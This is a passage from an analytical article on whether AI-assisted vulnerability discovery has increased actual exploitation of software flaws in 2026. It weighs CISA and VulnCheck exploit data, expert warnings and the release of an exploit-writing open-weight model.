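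The other explanation is that harm lags behind discovery. CISA adds a flaw to its list only when it has evidence of an attack, so the list always trails events. A third of the flaws it added in 2026 date from 2025 or earlier, so attackers keep finding unpatched machines for a long time. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, published in April, deSouza (2026) expected AI to make software harder to exploit eventually, but warned of a "critical window of risk" before then. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, said in November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away. Anthropic sells tools for finding flaws, but it also sees more undisclosed flaws than almost anyone.

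The evidence up to the end of August fits the first explanation better. Discoveries had doubled, and attackers were using more flaws than before, but there was no sign of a surge. The evidence from the autumn fits the second better, because VulnCheck's list appears to have grown at more than twice its earlier rate. The timing also hints at the second explanation. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can write working exploits, came out in August, and the British agency dates the rise in attacks from September. But attackers who mostly relied on poor security would have benefited from any cheap and capable agent, whether or not it could find new flaws.

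It is too early to judge the flaws from the busiest months. If attackers eventually exploit 1.4 percent of the 1,415 flaws that Microsoft fixed in October, the total will be about 20 instead of one. With a median delay of 80 days, half of those attacks would begin after 1 January 2027.
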